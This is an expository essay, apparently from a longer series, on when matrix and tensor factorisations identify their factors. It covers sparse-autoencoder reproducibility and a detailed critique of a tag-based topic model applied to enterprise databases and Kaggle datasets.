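Anchor words restrict M. Suppose that Y and MY are both nonnegative and both have an anchor word for each factor. In Y, the column for an anchor word has a single nonzero entry, so the same column in MY is a positive multiple of one column of M. MY has no negative entries, so neither does M. M⁻¹ turns MY back into Y, so by the same argument it has no negative entries either. A matrix and its inverse can both be nonnegative only if each row and column has a single nonzero entry, so M can only reorder and rescale the factors.

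Arora and colleagues also showed how to find the anchors efficiently. Each word has a pattern of co-occurrence with other words, and an ordinary word's pattern is a weighted average of the anchors' patterns, so the anchors are the corners of the cloud of patterns. Real vocabularies meet the separability condition only roughly. If "dough" is the anchor for a baking topic, one financial article that uses it to mean money breaks the condition. The anchor may also be a rare word that nobody would choose as the topic's name. Chen and Veloso compare their perfectly monosemic model to separability with a tag as the anchor, which makes the anchor a name by design.

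### Independent factors

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows negative numbers but assumes that the factors are statistically independent, so the amount of one factor in a row of data gives no information about the others. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the data are weighted sums of such factors, and at most one factor follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the factors are identifiable.

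For example, two independent factors that each take any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability fill a square when plotted against each other. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the square becomes a diamond. At a corner of the diamond, one coordinate is at its extreme and the other must be zero, so the new coordinates depend on each other even though they are uncorrelated. Only the original axes (or the same axes swapped or reversed) give independent coordinates. Two independent Gaussian factors with equal spread form a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle.

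However, named concepts are seldom independent. Children's films are often animated, and horror films are seldom made for children. On such data, ICA selects combinations that are as independent as possible, and these may differ from the genres.

### Sparse factors

Sparse autoencoders rely on a different assumption, that each row uses only a few factors. If every row used one factor, the rows would lie on lines through the origin, one for each factor. If rows use two factors at a time, they lie on planes. Documents about baking and borrowing fill one plane, documents about baking and sport fill another, and baking is the line where the planes meet. If baking appeared only alongside borrowing, we would see one plane and could not locate baking within it.

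In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove a general uniqueness result that holds even when there are more factors than columns. They assume the spark condition, under which two different codes with at most k active factors never produce the same row. Given enough rows for each combination of factors, any other factorisation that fits exactly with at most k active factors per row has the same factors, up to order and scale.

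One version of the theorem requires k + 1 random rows for every possible combination of k factors. With 16 factors and three active at a time, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 rows suffice. An SAE with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time has more than 10<sup>96</sup> combinations, so no dataset could be large enough. Fewer rows may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The spark condition is also hard to check. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the overlap between the two most similar factors. Even when the solution is unique, training may not reach it. Dorrell (2026) writes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the most general global results require new formulations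 of the problem, while work on more standard formulations gives conditions for a local optimum.

### Three-way data

A third dimension in the data can identify the factors without any of these assumptions. Suppose the three documents are web pages and we count their words in each of two years. In the second year, each page contains the same amount of baking as in the first and twice as much borrowing. Each factor now has a strength for each year as well as its loadings and its amounts in the pages.

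The "sum" and "difference" factors fit the first year perfectly, but they cannot fit the second, whatever strengths they are given for that year. Changing their strengths only scales the sum or the difference, whereas in the second year borrowing increases while baking stays the same. Mixed factors that fit one table can therefore be detected by adding a second table in which the underlying factors change separately.

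Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, gives a short proof of the general condition, which Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. For k factors, the decomposition is unique up to order and scale if

κ<sub>A</sub> + κ<sub>B</sub> + κ<sub>C</sub> ≥ 2k + 2

Here A, B and C are the three small tables, each with one column per factor. The Kruskal rank κ of a table is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent, meaning no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, all three Kruskal ranks are 2, so their sum just reaches the required 6. If baking had doubled too, the columns of yearly strengths would be identical, κ<sub>C</sub> would be 1, and the condition would fail. The second year's data would then be double the first year's and add no information.

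Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not always necessary. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) contains a more geometric proof that it is sufficient. In practice, the hard part is getting data in which the factors keep the same loadings from year to year and change only in strength.

### When the factors combine in curved ways

These results all concern weighted sums. A picture of a teapot is not a weighted sum of its viewing angle and its colour, so disentanglement researchers use neural networks that can learn curved relationships. Independence no longer identifies the factors when the model is that flexible.

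Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). Start with two or more independent factors that vary continuously. Infinitely many reversible functions mix them so thoroughly that every new factor depends on every old one, yet the new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the old. For two factors, one such function works in three steps:

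1. Rescale each factor, along a curve if necessary, so that it has a Gaussian distribution.
2. Rotate the resulting round cloud by 45 degrees.
3. Undo the rescaling.

If a network draws images from the old factors, adding the reverse of this function as a first step makes it draw the same images from the new factors. No number of images could distinguish the two networks. The theorem still allows a network to find the right factors, but only because of something other than the distribution of images, such as the network's design. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

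An extra observed variable can restore identifiability. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that each observation comes with a value u, such as the time of a recording or a class label. The factors must be independent once u is known, and their distributions must change with u in sufficiently varied ways. They train a network to distinguish observations paired with their own u from observations paired with a shuffled u. Under their assumptions, the network's internal representation recovers the factors.

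The reason is much the same as in the three-way example. If only one of two Gaussian factors varies more at another time, their round cloud stretches along that factor's axis. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) extended the result to variational autoencoders in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. If the factors are Gaussian and both their averages and their spreads change, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 suitably different values of the auxiliary variable u for n factors, or 21 values for ten factors. It then identifies the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly curved, rescaling of each. The auxiliary variable need not describe any of the factors, so a time stamp can be used to separate pitch from loudness.

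### Do two SAEs find the same latents?

Researchers can test the reproducibility of SAEs directly by training twice on the same data from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia-160M. They paired the latents of the two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1, perpendicular ones 0) in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for a larger SAE on the model Llama 3 8B.

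Some of the unshared latents were easy to name. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.865 out of 1, although the latent's partner in the other run was almost unrelated. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any other.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired decoder directions for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. The two findings are compatible because an average of 0.80 can combine many near-perfect pairs with many poor ones, and because the average covers only the decoder, not the encoder.

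In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2, varying only the SAEs' starting weights. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing the unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. The unstable latents often responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

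The unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the vector space. This resembles the freedom in M, but is confined to one part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data in which 80 directions were spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found structure in the plane, but divided it differently each time, so the latents there reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

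Measuring stability can also reveal a failure that naming can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomised GPT-2, the latents' names could still score well, as in the experiment by Heap and colleagues, but the share of stable latents collapsed. But an SAE with stable latents is not necessarily accurate. The version that penalises activity had almost no unstable latents, yet at similar sparsity it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

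### Conditions for identifiable SAEs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data give almost the same directions and almost the same codes, apart from order and sign. The definition includes the codes because two runs can agree on the directions and still produce different codes. If four latents lie in one plane, for instance, one encoder can describe a vector in that plane with one pair of latents, and another can do so just as accurately with the other pair. A latent's name would then apply to different texts in the two runs.

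Their main theorem requires two trained SAEs to meet four conditions:

- **Reconstruction:** the error is at most ε on almost every input.
- **Distinct directions:** for any two inputs, take all the latents that are active on either. Every code z that uses only these latents satisfies (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖², where D is the decoder and δ is small.
- **Varied combinations:** each latent appears in more than one combination, and no two latents always appear together.
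- **Varied strengths:** within each combination, the strengths of the active latents vary freely enough to fill a region with as many dimensions as there are active latents.

The lower bound in the inequality keeps D from shrinking the difference between two codes almost to nothing, so different codes can't produce nearly the same vector. The other conditions play the same role as the intersecting planes in the baking example. Under all four conditions, the two SAEs have the same directions and codes up to order and sign, within margins that shrink to zero as ε does. When Nelson and colleagues translated their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, they found that their original condition on strengths was too weak and replaced it.

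They then modified the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative values, added a penalty on overlapping directions, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer five times. The table shows the average similarity of paired directions, followed by the overlap in active latents, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
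|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.93, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.38 |

The artificial data was built from 4,096 random directions with 40 active at a time, and the full method was almost perfectly reproducible on it. On the language model, the full method reconstructed the vectors best but was the least consistent of the four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training settles on different solutions, and they acknowledge that the SAEs may be too small. The theorem gives researchers a target, but real SAEs do not yet come close to the agreement it describes.

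### What counts as the same latent

All these figures depend on how researchers match latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare latents by their decoder directions, the inputs on which they are active, and how removing them changes the model's output. They prove that the first two comparisons can give opposite results, even in SAEs that reconstruct every vector exactly. Two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, or always be active together but have directions at right angles.

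They also replace one-to-one pairing with a method that can divide a latent among several partners. It weights each latent by its average squared activity, then moves all the weight from one SAE to the other, favouring moves between latents with similar activity. In two SAEs trained on a tiny model of children's stories, one latent from each responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. A one-to-one matching would pair the two latents without showing that the second also covered other material.

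The tests covered four small language models, with at least five training runs for each SAE size. In the three larger models, the least active latents, with about 10% of the total weight, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between runs. The most active, with about half the weight, accounted for 16–29%. A name for a highly active latent is therefore more likely to carry over to another run. In the tiny model, the mismatch was about 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals, but this difference was not consistent in the larger models. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that a good match does not establish that two latents have the same meaning.

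*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features. Better training may eventually make that caution unnecessary, but it would not name the factors. The conditions in these theorems do not refer to concepts or words, so a factor that meets them all may still be something people have never needed to talk about. For example, the factors in the sparse factorisations of small photograph patches that Hillar and Sommer discuss are Gabor functions, striped patterns that fade towards their edges. Engineers have a word for the whole family but no one has a word for a specific member, such as the one with narrow stripes, tilted at 40 degrees, in the upper left corner.

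## What happens when tags are used to choose the factors?

Since the data do not determine the mixing matrix M, we can choose it so that each factor corresponds to a tag. Chen and Veloso, of J. P. Morgan's AI research group, developed this idea to help identify which database columns hold which concepts. For example, a bank may require every customer's account balance to be positive. A program can check this only if it is told that the balances are in the ACCT_BAL column of the ACCOUNTS table. Large organisations often have no complete record of where each concept is stored, especially after mergers have combined several systems. Chen and Veloso call this gap metadata debt, and they aim to fill it using the few systems that someone has already tagged.

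### Three databases and two tags

Their toy example has three databases, A, B and C, of which C is an old system with no tags. ACCOUNTS and TXNS are names of tables, and the rest are names of columns (FIRST and LAST hold a customer's names):

| | "account" | "transaction" | ACCOUNTS | TXNS | ACCT_ID | AMOUNT, PAYEE | FIRST, LAST | ACCT_BAL, DATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
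| B | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | ? | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Chen and Veloso's first method starts with latent semantic indexing (LSI), an early topic model. LSI uses the truncated singular value decomposition, the standard factorisation with factors at right angles. It cannot handle question marks, so they replace each one with 0.5. ACCT_BAL and DATE, which all three systems have, get loadings of zero, so the calculation must also have subtracted each column's average.

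If we reverse the signs of both factors, which is harmless, LSI gives these loadings:

| | "account" | "transaction" | ACCOUNTS | TXNS | ACCT_ID | AMOUNT, PAYEE | FIRST, LAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0 | −0.53 | 0.53 |
| Factor 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

Factor 1 is the puzzling difference between the two tags, and factor 2 is their sum. The paper prints opposite signs for factor 2's tag loadings, but this must be a misprint. With those signs, the two factors would not be at right angles. Chen and Veloso also describe the second factor as a sum.

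### Inverting the tag block

We can rescale each factor so that its tag loadings are 1 or −1. This multiplies its other loadings by the same amount:

| | "account" | "transaction" | ACCOUNTS | TXNS | ACCT_ID | AMOUNT, PAYEE | FIRST, LAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Factor 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |

Half the sum of the two rows has a loading of 1 on "account" and 0 on "transaction". Half of factor 2 minus factor 1 has the reverse. In matrix form, the tag block is [[1, −1], [1, 1]], and we multiply by its inverse, M = ½[[1, 1], [−1, 1]]. The same M applies to the other loadings:

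| | "account" | "transaction" | ACCOUNTS | TXNS | ACCT_ID | AMOUNT, PAYEE | FIRST, LAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account factor | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Transaction factor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

This model is perfectly monosemic, and it fits the data exactly as well as LSI. System A now has 1/3 of the account factor and −1/6 of the transaction factor. For ACCT_ID, that gives 2 × 1/3 + 2 × (−1/6) = 1/3, and adding back the column's average of 2/3 gives the correct entry, 1.

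The general rule follows from what we want. If the new tag block MY<sub>t</sub> is to be the identity matrix I, then M must be Y<sub>t</sub>⁻¹. Only a square table can have an inverse, so there must be as many tags as factors. The tags must also be independent, meaning that no tag's loadings are a weighted sum of the other tags' loadings. Two tags that always occur together would break this condition. With fewer tags than factors, we could add any untagged factor to the account factor without changing its tag loadings, so the tags would no longer settle what the account factor contains. (The opposite case, more tags than factors, is a problem of its own.)

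The rule also determines what the new factors are. The new amounts are X̃ = (M⁻¹)'X, so with M = Y<sub>t</sub>⁻¹:

X̃' = X'Y<sub>t</sub>

The right-hand side is the model's approximation of the tag columns. A system's amount of the account factor is therefore the model's fitted value for its "account" tag. The loadings show how to rebuild each ordinary column from the fitted tags.

Economists use the same rule on economic statistics. Stock and Watson (2016), in *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics*, call it the "named factor" normalisation. If the first naming variable is the price of oil, the first factor becomes the oil price factor. For the block to have an inverse, they require the naming variables to differ enough from one another and to represent groups of the other variables well enough. *High-dimensional dynamic factor models* (2022) makes the same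 observation that the rule selects the common parts of the first few variables as the factors.

### The formula in the theorem

The theorem that Chen and Veloso print for this step uses a different M. In LSI, Y = S<sup>1/2</sup>V', where S is a diagonal matrix of the factors' strengths and V has a row for each tag and each ordinary column. V<sub>t</sub> consists of the rows for the tags. The theorem sets M = V<sub>t</sub>S<sup>−1/2</sup>, which gives:

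MY = V<sub>t</sub>S<sup>−1/2</sup>S<sup>1/2</sup>V' = V<sub>t</sub>V'

The new tag block is then V<sub>t</sub>V<sub>t</sub>', which is the identity only if the rows of V<sub>t</sub> are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others). The proof relies on V being orthogonal, but the orthogonality of V's complete columns doesn't guarantee that a few of its rows are orthonormal. If they are, and there are as many tags as factors, the tag rows account for the full length of every column of V. Every ordinary column would then have loadings of zero, and the model would contain only tags.

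For the three databases, the printed formula gives a tag block with about 0.06 on the diagonal and −0.01 elsewhere. The correct formula is M = (V<sub>t</sub>')⁻¹S<sup>−1/2</sup>, which equals Y<sub>t</sub>⁻¹, so the theorem's conclusion still holds whenever the inverse exists.

The loadings printed for the toy example are also wrong. They give the account factor 0.62 on ACCOUNTS, −0.03 on AMOUNT and 1.11 on TXNS, so the factor named "account" would load more heavily on the transactions table than on the accounts table. No choice of M could produce these numbers, because ACCOUNTS and AMOUNT have equal and opposite loadings on both LSI factors and therefore on any mixture of them.

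### Why the identity is not evidence

The inverse exists for almost any set of tags, including wrong ones. Suppose that a clerk mixes up the labels and attaches "account" to system C and "transaction" to system A. The same procedure gives an identity tag block again, and the two factors still rebuild the table exactly. Only the other loadings change:

| | Account factor, real tags | Transaction factor, real tags | Account factor, shuffled tags | Transaction factor, shuffled tags |
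|---|---|---|---|---|
| "account" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "transaction" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ACCOUNTS | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TXNS | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| ACCT_ID | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| AMOUNT, PAYEE | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| FIRST, LAST | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

With the shuffled tags, the account factor goes with systems that have no account IDs. Someone who knows what the columns mean can see that this is wrong, but the tag block is the identity matrix with both the original and the shuffled tags. This is because we chose M to draw the axes through the tags, and the result would be the same if the tags were arbitrary words such as "Tuesday" and "green". Stock and Watson likewise warn economists that the naming is only a normalisation and has no structural content by itself.

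In a large table, shuffled tags would have little relation to the ordinary columns, so their loadings before the change would usually be close to zero. But the inverse scales even small loadings up to 1 on the diagonal, so a tag that the factors barely reproduce gets the same diagonal loading as one they reproduce almost perfectly.

Even with correct tags, a factor's loadings depend on which other tags are in the model. Suppose we keep the "account" tag on system A but replace the "transaction" tag on B with a "legacy" tag on C. The account factor's loading on FIRST rises from 0 to 2, and its loading on ACCT_ID falls from 2 to 0, although nothing about accounts has changed. This happens for the same reason that a variable's coefficient in a regression depends on which other variables are included. We therefore can't read a row of loadings as a description of its concept alone.

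### Testing the names

A useful test is one the model could fail. One option is to hide some of the known tags before fitting the model and see whether it recovers them from the ordinary columns. People rarely record that a tag doesn't apply, so false alarms are hard to count. But we can check how highly the model ranks the hidden tag among all the tags it could have chosen, and compare that with guessing the most popular tags.

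A second option is to repeat the whole procedure with shuffled tags and see how much worse the results are. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a similar control for probes, which are small models trained to predict a label from a neural network's internal representation. They assigned a random label to each word in the vocabulary, so a probe could score well only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. In predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Probes on two layers of the language model ELMo differed only slightly in accuracy but greatly in selectivity.

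The shuffle should preserve any pattern that could produce a good score for the wrong reason. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting one of a language model's internal states will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. In a catalogue of datasets, one might similarly shuffle tags only among datasets from the same uploader, who may reuse both tags and column names.

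Some neural networks for medical prediction connect each hidden unit only to the genes in one known pathway and name the unit after that pathway. *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such models with control copies that had equally sparse but random connections. None of the pathway-based versions did significantly better, and three did significantly worse. The random copies were also about as good at finding relevant genes. In one model, 21 of the 100 top-ranked features were already known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 in its random copy. Good predictions and plausible-looking genes were therefore no evidence that the pathway names described what the units had learned. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that the pathway records may be too noisy or incomplete, so the result doesn't show that pathways are unimportant in biology.

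A third option is to use datasets left out of the fit. We would keep the loadings fixed, use each new dataset's ordinary columns to estimate how much of each factor it has, and then predict its tags. This is closest to what a bank needs when it finds an undocumented system.

### Missing tags and absent tags

Chen and Veloso's second method drops the 0.5s and leaves missing tags out of the error. The model isn't penalised for predicting a missing tag, because the tag may still apply. By contrast, a column name that doesn't appear in a database counts as 0 because it is definitely absent.

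This is fairer to untagged systems, but it creates a new difficulty because the toy table contains no tag that is known to be absent. *PU Learning for Matrix Completion* (Hsieh, Natarajan and Dhillon, 2014) points out that if the only known entries are ones, a table filled entirely with ones fits them perfectly. A model could therefore reduce its error on the tags by giving every tag to every system.

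The ordinary columns help prevent this, because their zeros are real and the model has to rebuild them from the same amounts X. It can't raise every system's amount of the account factor without changing its predictions for all the columns that load on that factor. Even so, if the model gives a tag a probability of 0.77, we can't assume that tags with that probability apply 77% of the time, because the data contain no examples of a tag not applying.

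Hsieh and colleagues keep the blanks as zeros and correct for the error this causes. One of their methods gives the blanks a different weight from the ones. Another raises the target for each known 1. If people record only a quarter of the tags that apply, it counts each recorded tag as 4 and each blank as 0, so that the average over all tags that apply is still 1. Their guarantees assume that every tag that applies has the same chance of being recorded. That is unlikely for tags chosen by people, who may remember "finance" and forget "cardiology".

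### Fitting the second model

The second method is a generalised low-rank model, a framework from Udell, Horn and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Low Rank Models*, that lets the user choose how to measure errors and what to penalise. Chen and Veloso fit it in four steps:

1. Fill each missing tag with 0.5 and compute a rough LSI.
2. Mix the factors so that each starts with its own tag, and add a little random noise to the amounts.
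3. Draw a random sample of the known entries.
4. Adjust X and Y to reduce the error on that sample plus the penalties.

The 0.5s affect only the starting point. The error in step 4 is the logistic loss, which suits entries that are either 0 or 1. For each entry, the model computes a score u by multiplying amounts and loadings as usual. The loss is log(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>) if the entry is 1 and log(1 + e<sup>u</sup>) if it is 0. A score of 3 gives a loss of 0.05 when the entry is 1 and 3.05 when it is 0. When the entry is 1, squared error is the same for a score of 3 as for a score of −1, although 3 is a confident and correct prediction.

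One penalty is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries in X and Y, multiplied by a number λ. It pushes small entries to zero. It also discourages mixing, because rotating the loadings (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41 but leaves the sum of squares at 1.

Other penalties tie the factors to their tags. Each factor must have a loading of exactly 1 on its own tag, and the absolute values of its other tag loadings should add up to at most 1. The paper mistakenly prints this limit as at least 1, but the fitted toy model follows the intended version.

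The starting point matters because the fit can settle on a poor solution. When Udell and colleagues fitted a model to census data, starting from the singular value decomposition gave a substantially lower final error than any of five random starts. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) proves that a carefully constructed start of this kind leads to accurate estimates for tables of zeros and ones with missing entries. The proof assumes that every entry is equally likely to be missing, whatever its value. In a catalogue, however, the missing entries are the tags nobody chose to add. The starting point that Chen and Veloso print also uses the formula from their theorem, so a program that followed it literally would not start with an identity tag block. The later steps may correct this.

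### A negative loading in the toy result

For the three databases, the second method gives this tag block:

| | "account" | "transaction" |
|---|---|---|
| Account factor | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Transaction factor | −1.00 | 1.00 |

This model isn't even approximately monosemic by the paper's definition, which allows no negative entries. The penalty limits only absolute values, so it allows −1.00. The model scores a system for the "account" tag by subtracting the system's amount of the transaction factor from its amount of the account factor. The subtraction that made LSI hard to interpret therefore remains, but in the column for the "account" tag instead of in a factor's row.

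System C has 2.24 of the account factor and 1.00 of the transaction factor. Its score for "account" is 2.24 − 1.00 = 1.24, and its score for "transaction" is 2.24 × 0.57 + 1.00 = 2.28. The function 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>) turns these scores into probabilities, which Chen and Veloso report as 0.77 and 0.91. They conclude that C should have both tags, which is sensible, since C has customers' names and balances as well as amounts and payees. However, the column names already make this clear, and with only three systems, none is left to test the model on.

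The model also gives a probability of 0.60 that C has an ACCT_ID column, which it doesn't. Chen and Veloso suggest that the bank could add the column to make C more compatible with its other transaction data. The prediction could equally be an ordinary error.

The highest loadings on the account factor are 2.73, for ACCT_BAL and DATE. All three systems have these columns, so they can't help distinguish accounts from anything else. Their loadings are high because this model, unlike the LSI version, doesn't adjust separately for how common a column is. The loading on the ACCOUNTS table is −0.44. If we named this factor from its loadings on the ordinary columns, we might not call it "account".

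### 25,161 datasets from Kaggle

Chen and Veloso then applied the second method to Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. On 4 December 2019, they collected the descriptions of 25,161 datasets, which included 857 different tags, 44,399 file names and 155,711 column names. The descriptions were untidy. A dataset of wine ratings had no tags, one of licence plates had the tag "law" but no file or column names, and another had columns called "amanda" and "apple".

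They estimated that using every entry would take about 12 days on one machine, so they sampled. For k factors, m rows and n columns, they drew 2k(m + n − k) entries, about twice the number needed to specify the factors. When they tested this rule on a model with a single factor, the final error per sampled entry stabilised at a sample of around 316,000 entries, slightly below the number the rule gives.

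The paper shows three factors, for the tags "finance" (655 uses), "astronomy" (70 uses) and "cardiology" (2 uses). The finance factor is positively associated with the columns "year", "project_is_approved" and "project_title", and with the tag "law and government". It is negatively associated with the tags "law" and "universities and colleges" and the columns "day", "sex" and "target". It is odd that "law and government" and "law" are at opposite ends, and the two project columns seem to come from funding applications, which are only a small part of finance. The astronomy factor includes variable names that suggest particle acceleration.

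Chen and Veloso find these results meaningful and take them as a sign that the method can learn even rare topics, which have too little data to train a separate classifier. The evidence is thin, because three factors out of a possible 857 may not be typical, and people easily find meaning in a list of high loadings, even in random numbers, where one factor was named "fascism". A factor fitted to two cardiology datasets can just repeat their column names, which will look relevant to cardiology even if they wouldn't help anyone find a third dataset.

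Sampling makes the rarest tags even harder to learn. With one factor per tag, the rule would draw only about 8% as many entries as the table contains, so each of the two "cardiology" tags would have roughly a 7% chance of being sampled. In most runs, neither would be sampled, and the factor's name would come only from its starting point and the rule that fixes its own tag loading at 1.

The results also depend on the penalty strength λ. With no penalty, every loading was nonzero. Chen and Veloso tried powers of ten from 0.001 to 1,000. The number of zeros rose sharply between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 10 or more the factors had almost no features left and the results became nonsensical. The three published factors come from the model with λ = 0.01. They also tried allowing only nonnegative loadings, which would rule out the −1.00 in the toy example. The results were similar, except that uninformative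 columns had loadings of zero instead of negative ones. Requiring the amounts X to be nonnegative made the fit unstable.

They suggest choosing λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model with some entries hidden and measuring its error on them. Udell and colleagues had already demonstrated this on artificial data. As they weakened the penalty, the error on the known entries kept falling, but the error on the hidden ones reached a minimum at about 0.5 and then rose, which a readable list of loadings would not show.

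Chen and Veloso report no such error for Kaggle, and no table of how often the model recovers hidden tags. Yet Chen's abstract for a 2020 JuliaCon talk on the method, *Enterprise data management with low-rank topic models*, lists extending known labels to new data and finding errors in existing labels among its uses, and both depend on how accurately the model recovers tags. The test would be easy for "finance", since hiding 65 of its 655 uses would leave 590 to learn from, but "cardiology" has only two uses, so hiding one would leave a single example.

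## In what other ways can labels tie a factor to a name?

Inverting the tag block gives every factor a perfect loading on its own tag, even when the tags are wrong. Other methods vary in how strictly they tie factors to labels. The loosest fits the factors without any labels and then looks for tags that describe them. A stricter method penalises factors that depart from the labels but still allows them to do so. A hard rule prevents a factor from being used in any row that lacks its label. Another option is to compute one of the two tables from the labels and learn only the other. Looser ties leave more factors without a clear name, but they make a match stronger evidence because the data could have failed to produce it.

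### Describing finished factors with tags

Lan, Waters and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse Factor Analysis for Learning and Content Analytics*, factorised a table of students' right and wrong answers to test questions. Their method, SPARFA, treats each factor as a concept that a student knows to some degree. It gives every question and student a score:

Z = WC + M

W holds how strongly each question involves each concept, C holds how well each student knows each concept, and M holds how easy each question is. A function such as 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns the score z into the probability of a correct answer.

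SPARFA limits the mixing of factors by assuming that each question involves only a few concepts. It also assumes that no entry of W is negative, because knowing a concept shouldn't make a correct answer less likely. Teachers or publishers have usually tagged the questions by subject, and SPARFA uses these tags only after the fit, to describe each concept by the tags on its questions.

In one test, Grade 8 students answered questions from a set of 80 on Earth science, and only 13.5% of the possible answers were available. Lan and colleagues set the number of concepts to five and obtained these descriptions:

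| Concept | Main tag | Second tag | Third tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes to land, 45% | Properties of soil, 28% | Uses of energy, 27% |
| 2 | Evidence of the past, 74% | Mixtures and solutions, 14% | Environmental changes, 12% |
| 3 | Alternative energy, 76% | Environmental changes, 19% | Changes from heat, 5% |
| 4 | Properties of soil, 77% | Environmental changes, 17% | Classifying matter, 6% |
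| 5 | Formulation of fossil fuels, 54% | Mixtures and solutions, 28% | Uses of energy, 18% |

Concepts 2, 3 and 4 each have one dominant tag, while concept 1 is a mixture of land, soil and energy. "Environmental changes" appears under three concepts, so it is at least 3-semic. A method that forced each factor onto one tag would have hidden all this. But the percentages add up to 100 for every concept, so they show how the three tags compare with one another, not how well they describe the concept together. A concept that matched none of the tags well could still have a main tag with 77%.

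Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interactive Recommending with Tag-Enhanced Matrix Factorization (TagMF)* that many recommender systems already add tags or similar information to the error they minimise. This makes the predictions more accurate but leaves no readable link between the tags and the factors. TagMF uses ratings, along with data on how relevant each tag is to each film, to work out how the tags relate to the factors and how much each tag matters to a particular viewer. A new viewer can then ask for more or less of a tag without rating any films.

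In two user studies, Loepp and colleagues compared a TagMF film recommender with one that used only ratings and one that used only tags. They report that combining ratings and tags improved the perceived quality of the recommendations. Users also found the recommendations more transparent and were more satisfied with the film they chose. These benefits don't require monosemantic factors, because the viewer sees only the tags. A request for more black humour may change a dozen factors at once.

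### Gene sets as a penalty

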